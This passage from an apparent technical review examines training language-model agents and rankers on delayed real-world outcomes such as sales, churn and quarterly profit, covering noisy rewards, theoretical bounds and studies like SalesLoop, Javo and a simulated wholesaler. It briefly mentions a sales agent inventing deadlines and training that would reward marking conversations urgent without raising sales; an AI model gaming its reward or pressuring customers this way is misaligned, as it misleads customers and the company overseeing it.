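The coin tosses wiped out the benefit of training on the true numbers. Levy also concludes that they usually did active harm, but the evidence for that is weaker, since 0.65 is only one standard deviation below the format-only result. The test was also small. All 16 of the model's attempts at a problem appear to have been scored with the same coin toss, so the luck could average out only across the 512 problems.

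Levy also trained models on real forecasting questions, using the actual outcomes as the reward. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, and he thought final outcomes were probably too noisy for efficient training at that scale. Training worked much better when he replaced the outcomes with a proxy metric, prices from the prediction market Polymarket. With 512 questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from −1.66 to −0.42 (higher is better), compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

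In a note added in October 2026, Levy says he ran these experiments without knowing about Bereket and Leskovec's finding, and that using the faulty rule weakens his outcome-based results. The thesis is therefore better evidence about noise combined with that rule than about noise alone. The rule may not explain everything, though, because it normally makes forecasts too extreme, while the models that failed on real questions always answered 50%, the least extreme forecast.

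Wrong answer keys are another kind of noise. Earlier studies reported that models learn almost as well from incorrect answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the data behind one such claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than when it was trained on correct answers, and no better than when it was rewarded only for the format of its answers.

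Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong answers and found no safe level. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. With half the answers wrong, five improved training algorithms all scored 3.1–7.3% below the ordinary algorithm trained on clean data. One of the five explicitly corrects for noise, and it fell short even though they gave it the true noise rate. Human errors did similar damage. In a sample of 600 database queries, 62% had mistakes, and models trained on the uncorrected version scored 5.7–12.1% lower than those trained on the corrected one.

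These results don't transfer directly to a market. A wrong answer in an answer key is wrong every time the model attempts the problem, so training reinforces the error. Luck with individual customers varies between conversations and can average out. It is closer to flipping rewards at random, and Zhu and Kang mention an earlier study by Lv and colleagues in which models still improved with up to 40% of rewards flipped. Zhu and Kang object that random flipping is unrealistic for automatic checkers, but that objection is much weaker for sales. Arithmetic also suggests that models should still learn despite random flips. If 40% of yes-or-no rewards flip, the average difference in reward between two behaviours shrinks to a fifth but keeps its sign, so the model needs roughly 25 times as many episodes.

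*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why some errors in an answer key do more harm than others. If the model never gives the wrong answer listed in the key, every attempt is marked wrong and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model sometimes gives that answer, training makes the error more common. The same should hold for misleading rewards in sales.

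Their remedy is to override the answer key when the model's most common answer to a problem stays the same and becomes more frequent over time. The method then treats that answer as correct. With half the answers replaced by ones the model would never give, the method raised average accuracy on mathematics tests from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the level the model reached with only a tenth of the answers wrong. It works because the correct answer tends to be the one the model gives most often. The company can't use the method in the same way, because a customer's decision to leave is a fact, not a mistake in the records. It could replace that decision with the model's opinion of whether the conversation went well, but then it would be training on that opinion instead of on what the customer did.

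### One score for a whole episode

If the conversations in a group all fail or all succeed, each reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that such a group contributes nothing to the update.

If a model solves a mathematics problem half the time, the chance that 16 attempts all get the same result is about 1 in 33,000. But at a conversion rate of 1.5%, 79% of groups of 16 conversations and 38% of groups of 64 contain no purchase. The groups that contain a purchase also provide a weaker training signal than mixed groups in mathematics. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the signal is strongest at a success rate of 50%. For a success rate $p$, it scales roughly with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at 50% and only 0.12 at 1.5%.

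*Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that any baseline calculated from the group itself has this flaw. One popular method, DAPO, discards groups whose outcomes are all the same and generates new ones. For a developer this uses some extra computing, but the company would be discarding conversations with real customers. It could instead use a fixed baseline of 1.5%, so that each failure makes the agent slightly less likely to repeat what it did, or put a whole month's conversations into one group. Both options avoid the zero learning signal, but they compare customers who have little in common.

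The practical harm from these empty groups is harder to determine. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models performed worse at points in training when more problems had only failed attempts (a correlation of −0.86). But a weak model will also fail more problems, so the correlation doesn't show which causes which. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several fixes and still describes the lack of a principled signal for such groups as an open problem. *TRCA* (2026) scores the intermediate steps because an agent can behave much better in one failed episode than in another.

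Company revenue is the extreme case because, if a whole quarter is one episode, the group has only one member, whose score always equals the group average. The company would need to compare that score with those from other quarters, or from simulated replays of the same quarter from a saved starting point.

### Can a final score match step-by-step scores?

It seems obvious that a score for every step should teach far more than one total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the difference can be modest. They assume that each step has a hidden value and that the final score is the sum of these values. A learner can then look for step values that add up to the recorded totals, much as someone with enough supermarket receipts could work out the price of each item even if the receipts showed only the items and the total. The learner's error in predicting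 how well a new policy (a new way of behaving) will do is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of episodes, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate sets of step values, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. *C*, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the new policy reaches any situation and takes a given action there more often than the old policy did.

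*C* compares single steps. Suppose an episode has ten separate steps and the new policy is twice as likely to make a particular choice at each. *C* is then 2, while the ratio for the whole episode is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Perhaps surprisingly, learning from totals does not depend on this larger ratio, which is the same product that makes importance weights erratic.

Jia and colleagues conclude that if step-by-step scores work better in practice, it is probably because of the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the total scores. An ordinary policy gradient uses a single advantage for the whole episode and doesn't solve for the value of each step. The theorem therefore describes what a company could learn from its records with a better method.

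In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated how many more episodes a learner needs when it sees only the sum of the step scores at the end. To get within ε of the best policy, it needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where *H* is the number of steps, against $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ with a score at every step. For a ten-step conversation, the company would therefore need about ten times as many episodes, ignoring constants. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid this extra factor of *H*.

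A purchase is a yes-or-no outcome, which is less informative than a sum. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* that learning is still possible if the chance of success follows a logistic curve, rising with a total computed from features of the episode. Their guarantee is weaker when success is rare, because part of it grows with the square root of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the chance of success. That part is about four times worse at 1.5% than at 50%.

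These guarantees don't extend to every problem. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied agents that gather their own data by trial and error. They found an algorithm that learns efficiently from final scores in many settings, but they also constructed a two-step problem where learning from final scores takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step-by-step scores. If the reward depends on *d* features, step-by-step scores require about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while final scores require a number that grows like $e^{d}$, up to a constant in the exponent. They also warn against fitting a reward model to the outcomes and then using it to guide exploration. In the worst case, the agent keeps returning to behaviour that can't reveal the model's errors and never learns the right policy.

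Ren and Xie found another exponential gap, for tasks that, like a combination lock, succeed only if every step is right. If each of *H* steps has two options and the data come from random choices, only one episode in $2^H$ succeeds, and the others give almost no information about which steps were right. Their bound implies that a learner needs at least $2^{H-2}$ episodes to get reasonably close to the best policy. For 20 steps this is about 262,000 episodes, or less than three quarters of a year's conversations at the example company. For 30 steps it is 268 million, or about 670 years of conversations. The data can cover every individual choice well and still be nearly useless, because the right choices so rarely occur together.

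A sale can be a little like this, since the agent may need to identify the right plan, quote the right price and complete the order without an error. But the bound assumes a learner that starts out not knowing which options are right. If a pretrained agent already gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, it completes all 20 in about 12% of its attempts, which makes the final score quite informative. Final scores are therefore much more useful for improving a nearly competent agent than for teaching a long strategy from scratch.

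### Assumptions a company would break

All these guarantees depend on coverage. If the agent has never suggested that a customer take a cheaper plan, no number of recorded conversations will show what that suggestion is worth. Instruction tuning can worsen the problem by making the agent's replies more uniform. Jia and colleagues, like Ren and Xie, also assume that a single fixed policy produced all the episodes independently, but a company may change its model, prompts and prices several times a year.

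Ren and Xie also assume that the outcome is right on average, given what happened in the episode. Season and staff effort can break this assumption, much as targeting customers who are already keen to buy distorts advertising results.

A policy gradient has some protection against this. The agent chooses its words partly at random, so among conversations that begin the same way, it uses the warmer style in a random subset. A promotion then raises the scores of both styles equally, which adds noise to the update but doesn't favour either style.

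Stale data can remove that protection. Suppose the agent mentions the annual plan in 60% of its December conversations, when a promotion raises conversion to 2%. By the time the results arrive, it does so in only 40%. If the company trains on the December episodes without importance weights, and uses its yearly average of 1.5% as the baseline, the promotion alone pushes the agent back toward mentioning the annual plan. In terms of the log-odds of mentioning it, the push per conversation is

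$$(0.020-0.015)\times(0.6-0.4)=0.001$$

In fresh conversations, a real advantage of 0.1 percentage points would produce a push of 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.00024. The false lesson is about four times as strong as the true one. It also grows in proportion to the number of conversations, so more December data doesn't average it out. Correct importance weights would remove it, but capped weights leave some of it. A simpler solution is to compare December conversations only with each other.

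Staff effort is harder to deal with if it responds to the agent. Suppose the company's salespeople have time for 5,000 follow-up calls a quarter and use the agent's notes to decide whom to call. When the agent marks a conversation as urgent, that customer gets a call and is more likely to buy, but another customer loses the call. Training would reward marking conversations as urgent even if total sales stayed the same. Choosing at random which conversations to mark wouldn't expose the problem, because the marked ones do lead to purchases more often. The company would have to compare whole sales teams or regions, each with its own staff, which would reduce its 100,000 results a quarter to perhaps a few dozen.

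## Has training on real, delayed outcomes worked?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from real outcomes. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where a person rates an action without seeing what it leads to, because a system trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They propose grounded rewards, which measure the action's effects. For example, a tutoring agent could be rewarded based on a student's exam results.

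"Welcome to the Era of Experience" lists profit, sales and income as possible rewards, along with productivity, visits and likes. The list mixes outcome signals with proxy metrics such as likes. The paper claims only that such numbers are abundant and that an agent could learn from them. It reports no experiment on any business quantity and doesn't examine how much of a company's profit depends on one agent. One of its main examples of success is AlphaProof, which learned mathematics by generating about 100 million formal proofs. Unlike a market, a proof checker gives immediate and exact feedback.

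Silver and Sutton sketch a system in which a neural network combines several grounded signals into a reward that suits the user's goal, rather than one in which the agent maximises one such number. The user's feedback adjusts the network over time. Managers at the example company who disliked the invented deadlines could say so, and the reward would change. But relying on feedback brings back some of the human judgement that grounded rewards were supposed to replace.

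### A lead-ranking model at a carmaker

*SalesLoop* applies a version of this idea to real conversions. Chenyu Zhang of the carmaker Li Auto built the lead-ranking model, which scores each lead using 47 facts about it and the transcripts of earlier sales conversations. Salespeople focus on the 10,000 highest-scoring leads each day. Each monthly update turns the results of the 30-day window into rewards.

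The reward for lead *i* is

$$R_i = y_i\cdot\frac{1}{\log_2(r_i+1)}\cdot\left(1-\frac{\tau_i}{30}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the lead converted and 0 otherwise, $r_i$ is the rank the model gave it, and $\tau_i$ is the number of days it took to convert. A lead that converts after three days earns 0.9 if the model ranked it first and about 0.09 if the model ranked it 1,000th. A lead that converts on day 30 earns nothing, just like one that never converts.

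The speed bonus is a questionable proxy for intent to buy a car, since a customer who takes four weeks to decide has still bought one. The rank factor is also odd, because it gives the least credit for buyers whom the model ranked low, although those are the buyers training should teach it the most about.

The system treats each training batch of 64 leads as a group and calculates advantages *A* as in the group-based rule. It then minimises

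$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(A/0.1)\;\|\;\mathrm{softmax}(s)\big)+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$$

where *s* are the model's scores. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's shares are from the target shares. The last term is ordinary training to predict whether each lead converts.

In this objective, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward if only one lead in a batch converts. Rank and speed therefore matter only when at least two leads convert, which happens in about a quarter of randomly drawn batches at a 1.5% conversion rate. In those batches, even a small difference in reward has a large effect. If two buyers have rewards of 0.10 and 0.09, the target gives the first about 400 times the share of the second.

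The method still did better than the alternatives on historical data. Of the initial model's top 10,000 leads, 6.37% converted, compared with 7.56% of *SalesLoop*'s. A version that used the new outcomes only for ordinary prediction reached 6.61%, so most of the gain came from training the model to compare leads. Removing the speed bonus lowered precision by only 2% relative to the full system.

The field test ran for 160 days from 26 December 2025 in two provinces and covered 16.5 million leads. Zhang randomly assigned 280 salespeople to either the model updated monthly or a fixed copy of the initial model.

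| | Province A | Province B |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople in each group | 60 | 80 |
| Conversions with monthly updates | 2,142 | 2,653 |
| Conversions with the frozen model | 2,046 | 2,441 |
| Difference | +4.7% (p = 0.047) | +8.7% (p = 0.002) |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the updates made no difference. Randomising salespeople is a strength because each team's total sales then include the effect of staff effort. But the comparison uses 9,282 conversions, far fewer than the roughly 250,000 expected from 16.5 million leads at a 1.5% conversion rate.

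The p-values are probably too small because they come from comparing the groups week by week, and a team that happened to have slightly better salespeople would tend to win every week. Even if luck in individual conversions were the only source of noise, the gap in Province A would be about 1.5 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.14, though the evidence from Province B is much stronger.

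The timing raises another doubt. The treatment group in Province B was already 12.5% ahead in January, although both groups started with the same model and no lead from the test could complete its 30-day window before 25 January. Chance or a stronger team is a better explanation than the one Zhang gives, an early benefit of the feedback loop. The overall result doesn't depend on this January gap, though, because the treatment group was also ahead from February onward, by 6.9% in Province A and 8.6% in Province B.

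The control model was frozen, so by June it was relying on data from the previous July to September, and the widening gap may partly reflect its decline. A third group with ordinary monthly retraining would have shown whether the reward-based method added anything in the field. The offline scores after one update and after four are identical, which doesn't support Zhang's claim that the gains compound with each update.

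*SalesLoop* relied heavily on a warm start. After supervised training on 9.2 million past leads, and before any reward-based update, the model placed 44% of the following week's conversions in the top tenth of its ranking. The monthly reward-based updates then used a tenth of the original learning rate. Because they refined a model that already worked, the test can't show whether they could have produced one from scratch.

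*SalesLoop* is also a lead-scoring model, not an agent, so it can't invent a deadline or look for another way to close a sale. Its training adjusts the scores directly instead of using a policy gradient. The test is fairly good evidence that delayed conversions can improve a model's predictions, but it provides little evidence about whether they can give an agent a goal.

### Forecasts of real events

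Forecasting comes closer to the way developers train agents, because a language model searches or reasons at length before it gives an answer. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and companies. The model saw only news published before a cutoff date and gave a probability that the event would happen. A separate model with access to later news determined the outcome. The forecaster then received the reward

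$$y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is its forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened. The model made four forecasts for each event, and training favoured those that scored above their average.

The tests of the trained model used 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 500 generated questions, all about later events. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened.

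| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 |

The trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters, but the untrained model was barely better than answering 50% every time. Some of the gain may come from learning something simple, such as how often the events in these questions happen. Comparing the trained model with a constant forecast at that rate would help show how much.

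The result still contrasts with Levy's experiments, in which training on real outcomes led models to answer 50% to every question. Turtel and colleagues used a much larger model and didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. Either difference could explain the better result.

The delay in this experiment was artificial. The events had already happened when training began, so the model could learn from each forecast immediately and no episode went stale. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, made their models wait for the outcomes. Their system works on a daily cycle:

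1. At 20:00, the agent receives about 500 questions that should resolve the next day. It makes four attempts at each, searching the web at least once before giving a probability.
2. The system stores each unfinished episode, including the searches, the results and the forecast.
3. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes and adds the reward $-(p-y)^2$ to the stored episodes.
4. It replays the completed episodes and updates the model with the group-based rule. The update ignores the text of the search results, because the agent didn't write it.

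While one batch waits for its outcomes, the model trains on the previous day's batch. Each batch is therefore slightly stale, by about one round of training, when the model learns from it.

Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while Brier scores and calibration error fell. The paper plots these gains but doesn't tabulate them. On a separate five-day test with other question formats, all three models improved on their untrained versions, and some of them beat GPT-5.4 with web search on some days. The experiment had no comparison group trained on meaningless rewards, so part of the gain may come from practice at searching and answering in the right format.

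Even with a one-day wait, the system couldn't retrieve 36% of outcomes on time, on average, and it discarded the corresponding questions. Han and colleagues describe longer delays as an unsolved problem. A company that excluded every customer whose outcome was still unknown would likewise have less data, and if those customers differed from the rest, the remaining data would also be misleading.

### What made these outcomes learnable

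| Case | Outcomes | Wait | What the model decides before each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SalesLoop* | One per lead, for millions of leads | Up to 30 days | One score |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 events | None in training | One forecast |
| *FutureWorld* | About 320 usable events a day | One day | A few searches and one forecast |
| Churn at the example company | One per customer | 90 days | One or more whole conversations |
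| Revenue at the example company | One per quarter | A quarter | About 100,000 conversations |

All three successful cases had many separate outcomes, so good and bad luck could average out. They also had short waits for outcomes and very few decisions behind each one. The total amount of outcome data was not especially large. The 5,120 events in *Future-as-Label* could provide at most 5,120 bits of information, less than half the maximum for one quarter of the sales agent's conversions.

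Forecasting has two further advantages. Changing a forecast always changes its score, while switching between the sales agent's two styles changes the customer's decision in only about one in a thousand conversations. Because a forecast doesn't affect the event, the model can also make four forecasts of the same event and have them all scored against its outcome, whereas the sales agent gets only one attempt with each customer.

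Churn shares some of these features. The company has many customers, and they mostly leave independently of each other. The 90-day wait for an outcome is three times as long as in *SalesLoop*, which is awkward but manageable with monthly updates. The harder problem is that each outcome follows one or more long conversations and three months of other influences. A model that ranks customers by their risk of leaving could probably learn from churn much as *SalesLoop* learned from conversions, but an agent would find it harder to learn what to say to keep them.

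Company revenue has none of these features, and dividing it up by customer would fix only the number of outcomes.

### Agents trained on revenue or retention

There appears to be no published case of a language-model agent trained with revenue, churn or retention itself as the reward. Companies may have done this privately. Published work on selling agents often uses simulated markets, as Bansal and colleagues did with their wholesaler. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a seller to increase its share of the gains from bargaining with simulated buyers. *SalesRLAgent* (2025) claims a 43.2% increase in real conversion rates, but its system predicts whether a sales conversation will succeed and offers guidance.

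Other systems use real customer behaviour indirectly. Meta trained a model to predict clicks on adverts and used its predictions as rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the reward is a predicted "Love" reaction to a reply from Meta's assistant. The developers chose that reaction because users who gave it more often were more likely to remain active in their second week, but retention itself was not the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) similarly describes experiments with models that predict user signals such as emoji reactions.

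The closest case to training on sales is Javo, a commercial sales agent. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes how Javo first learned to imitate the seller's side of real conversations. It then trained on 190,000 pairs of replies from similar points in different conversations. The preferred reply in each pair came before a stated intention to buy, a booking or a sales lead, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Only 17.4% of the conversations in the full dataset had a recorded outcome.

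These pairs seem to have changed the agent's behaviour. On a benchmark with simulated customers, imitation alone scored 6.51 out of 10, and adding the pairs raised this to 7.13. However, the agent's success rate on a test of following store policy fell from 70% to 58% without further training on the shops' rules, and rose to 73% with it.

Tannenbaum then ran a randomised trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, and by 16.9% compared with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Javo didn't learn from this revenue, because its developers had frozen the model before the trial. The trial also didn't include a version of Javo trained only by imitation, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the outcome-based pairs.

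There is reason to be cautious about these figures. Together, they imply that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6%, which is surprising for a chat window that only 8% of visitors used. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports no independent statistical review.

The nearest case for retention is Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues describe its training in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They trained a model on real users' behaviour to predict 39 things that might follow each reply, such as agreement, a complaint or a return within a certain number of days. They then combined 26 of these predictions into one score and trained Ash to prefer replies with higher scores. They report that the new version significantly improved long-term retention in a live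 test.

They also tried choosing replies only by the predicted chance that the user would return. In simulated conversations, this improved predicted retention by less than half as much as the combined score did. The predicted chance of return barely differed from one reply to another. The chosen reply's typical advantage was 0.010, compared with 0.140 for the combined score.

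## What changes when an agent is trained on a quarter's profit?

The closest published work to training an agent on a company's quarterly profit was done in simulation. Bansal and colleagues built SMB Bench, which includes a simulated produce wholesaler, to study whether agents can learn from consequences that arrive weeks after a decision.

The agent runs the wholesaler's buying desk for 90 days. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Each morning the agent starts a new conversation, in which it can see business records, suppliers' quotes and its own notebook. It places orders and decides which of the six customers to protect from shortages. If stock runs short, the simulator buys the missing produce for protected customers at a local market, for about 2.5 times the wholesale price, while unprotected customers get a short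 delivery.

Each of six businesses comes in three versions that look identical on the first morning. In normal quarters, a business that delivers short loses the sale and pays a 5% fee. In customer-loss quarters, the customer also orders less afterwards, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce that customer's volume by two-thirds. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable for orders placed from day 21.

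The simulator calculates profit once, after the last day:

$$\text{Profit}=R-(G+W+S+O+L)$$

*R* is revenue, *G* the cost of goods sold, *W* spoilage, *S* compensation for short deliveries and *O* operating costs. The last term, *L*, is a charge for orders the business will lose over the next 28 days because it let customers down. Ordinary accounts don't include this charge, so a real company that drove away its restaurants in March would report much of the damage in the following quarter. The simulated figure is therefore a better outcome signal than real quarterly profit. Bansal and colleagues also kept only delayed effects that cost an inattentive buyer at least 0.25% of revenue in four of the six businesses.

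### How untrained models did

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Solver with perfect foresight | +$16,923 |
| Scripted expert | +$10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best of 16 models | +$7,749 |
| Fixed buying rule | +$6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the worst of 16 models | −$8,667 |

The fixed rule estimates demand from the past two weeks and buys from the cheapest supplier with a 1.5-day buffer. Across 859 runs, only three of the 16 frontier models earned more on average than the rule did, and none beat it reliably.

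Simple rules do well in other simulated businesses too. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents $1 million and a software start-up to run for 500 days. Only three of 16 models ended their best run with more money than they started with, and none reached the $15.8 million that a set of fixed rules earned. But the rules had an advantage, because the researchers had searched for the settings that worked best in the simulator. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), a simulated clothes shop, no model matched the best scripted policy on average over 30 to 45 days. The software around a model also matters. Most of the same models scored well above that policy's average when they ran the shop for a year with different agent software.

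The notebooks in SMB Bench help explain the poor results. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters, played by nine of the models, in which short deliveries shrank later orders. In 69 quarters (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. In only 12 (3.7%), it also extended protection to all six customers within three mornings. Some models had little left to change. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was already protecting 93.5% of its customers' product lines by day 14. But Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 quarters and never acted on it promptly.

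One run shows how an agent can solve this credit assignment problem. Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2 and compared them with the other four on day 10. The unprotected four had cut their orders by 40–50%, while the protected two had not, so the agent protected them too that morning. This was in effect a small controlled experiment, although the agent had not assigned the customers at random.

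Models also failed to follow their own demand forecasts. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. When the researchers replayed 50 episodes of bad shortages and placed the extra orders that the model's notes called for, the quarter's result improved by 1.3–2.7% of sales.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found a similar gap at a simulated electronics importer. Four models noticed 84–88% of hidden disruptions, such as a congested port, usually within a week. Two of the four still ran up higher costs than a rule that used none of the warning signs. Some models ordered too little too late, and others overpaid for protection. The detection rate may be so much higher than the 21.4% in SMB Bench because the prompt described the possible disruptions and the agent's actions could not cause them. In SMB Bench, the agent had to trace falling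 orders to its own deliveries weeks earlier.

### Training from saved mornings

Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, using a small adapter. They used four businesses for training, a fifth to choose instructions and settings, and a sixth for the final test. The training worked as follows:

1. Take a recorded quarter that a frontier model played at one of the training businesses, and choose a morning between day 60 and day 85.
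2. Replay the recorded decisions up to that morning, which restores the business exactly as it stood.
3. Let Qwen continue to the end of the quarter four separate times.
4. Give a continuation a reward of 1 if it finishes without an error and earns more than the recorded quarter did. Otherwise, give it 0.
5. Convert the four rewards into advantages and update the adapter.

The advantage formula comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

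$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\bar R+\epsilon}$$

$R_i$ is now the reward, $\bar R$ is the share of the four continuations that won, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one continuation wins, it gets an advantage of +3. If two win, they get +1 each. The losers get −1 in both cases. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method maximises the logarithm of the chance of success instead of the chance itself, which gives more weight to cases where success is rare. The group-based rule described earlier would give a lone winner about +1.7. Extra weight on rare wins would be risky with real sales, where more of those wins come from luck.

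The run consisted of four updates, each using four mornings with four continuations, or 64 continuations in total. At one bit each, the rewards supplied at most 64 bits, less than a third of the 208 bits (26 bytes) in the update that improved a Qwen model at mathematics. In seven of the 16 groups of four, no continuation won, and in one group all four did, so the model could learn nothing from those eight groups. In another group, the only losing continuations were ones that had failed to finish. That leaves seven groups in which the reward distinguished better buying from worse.

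### Removing the luck

So little data can be useful only because the results are less noisy than real sales. The four continuations share the same first 60 to 85 days and then the same random events, including the same shoppers and late trucks. Subtracting the recorded quarter's profit from each one's profit cancels everything that happened before the chosen morning and much of the luck afterward.

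If two results each have standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

In the earlier revenue example, the company needed about 390 quarters per version to detect a 1% effect, assuming the versions' results were independent. If shared events raised the correlation between those results to 0.99, it would need about four quarters per version.

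One group from the training run started on day 60 of a supplier-shock quarter in which the recorded buyer, Gemini 4 Argon, went on to lose $3,632:

| Continuation | Ordered in the first three days | Later short deliveries | Quarter's profit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First winner | 1,364 kg | 19 kg | −$2,725 | +1 |
| Second winner | 956 kg | 30 kg | −$2,883 | +1 |
| Switched protection off | 667 kg | 110 kg | −$3,725 | −1 |
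| Ran out of cash | 642 kg | 60 kg | −$3,737 | −1 |

All four lost money, and the two winners were rewarded only for losing less than the recorded buyer. The results differ by about $1,000, but the untrained model's quarterly losses at the test business ranged from $1,373 to $13,913, so comparing separate quarters would have hidden these differences.

Some luck remains. If no truck arrives late after the chosen morning, the continuation that keeps the least stock may score highest, and training will then reinforce a risky habit. Only training on different mornings can average out this luck, and this run used 16.

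A real company can't rerun a morning from a saved state. It can split its customers at random between two versions of the agent, but the customers in the two groups will still differ. The company could build a simulator of itself, but it would have to specify how much a short delivery or a rude reply reduces later orders, which is what it hoped to learn from its business outcomes. Bansal and colleagues took demand patterns and price ranges from public data for their simulator, but they specified in advance how customers respond to being let down.

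Starting late also removed most of the delay in a quarterly result. Each continuation covers only the last 5 to 30 days, so training never compared different decisions from the first two months. The score still includes some later damage through the charge for lost orders.

### Results at the unseen business

Bansal and colleagues tested the trained and untrained models on 12 quarters each at the sixth business, with identical instructions.

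| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times the agent withdrew protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with every customer protected from the first day | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Recognised in its reasoning that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit, ± standard error | −$5,984 ± $834 | −$4,495 ± $767 |

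The clearest change is that the trained agent never withdrew its protection in a normal or customer-loss quarter. In its worst quarter, the untrained model misread one onion order and switched protection off 31 times in two days. If each of those counts as a withdrawal, almost half of the untrained model's withdrawals came from that quarter.

The trained model earned an average of $1,489 ± $1,133 (standard error) more per quarter, with a 95% range from about −$700 to +$3,700. It did better in eight of the 12 quarters when matched by random seed, the number that fixes a quarter's random events. But one supplier-shock quarter accounted for $10,731 of the $17,867 total gain, and without it the average gain would be about $650. The trained model also had only two fewer large-loss quarters, which could easily be chance.

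The largest average improvement came in the supplier-shock quarters. The gain did not come from saving customers in the four customer-loss quarters, which were designed to test that. The untrained model had no short deliveries in those quarters at this business, so training had none to prevent.

Steadier protection was also expensive. The trained agent spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency local produce, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190. About 90% of that spending came when it could have bought wholesale on credit in time. The agent held less than a day's stock, but deliveries took 1.3 days. Bansal and colleagues suspect it kept stock low because of an instruction to hold no more than it could sell before prices were marked down. It protected customers as instructed, but couldn't do so cheaply with so little stock.

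### How much came from the base model and the instructions?

The same project measured the effects of a newer base model (Qwen3.8 instead of Qwen3.6) and of better instructions, which included advice from wholesalers and a formula for estimating the demand hidden by empty shelves.

| Change | Last 30 days, from 24 saved mornings | Full quarters, fifth business | Full quarters, sixth business |
|---|---|---|---|
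| Newer base model | +$2,944 ± $1,038 | About +$20,400 | Not measured |
| Better instructions | +$959 ± $332 | About +$9,800 | Not measured |
| Outcome training | Not measured | +$1,203 ± $2,562 | +$1,489 ± $1,133 |

The $2,944 gain from a newer model and the $1,489 gain from training can't be compared directly, because the columns describe different tasks. The first gain covers 30 days, and the second covers a quarter at a different business.

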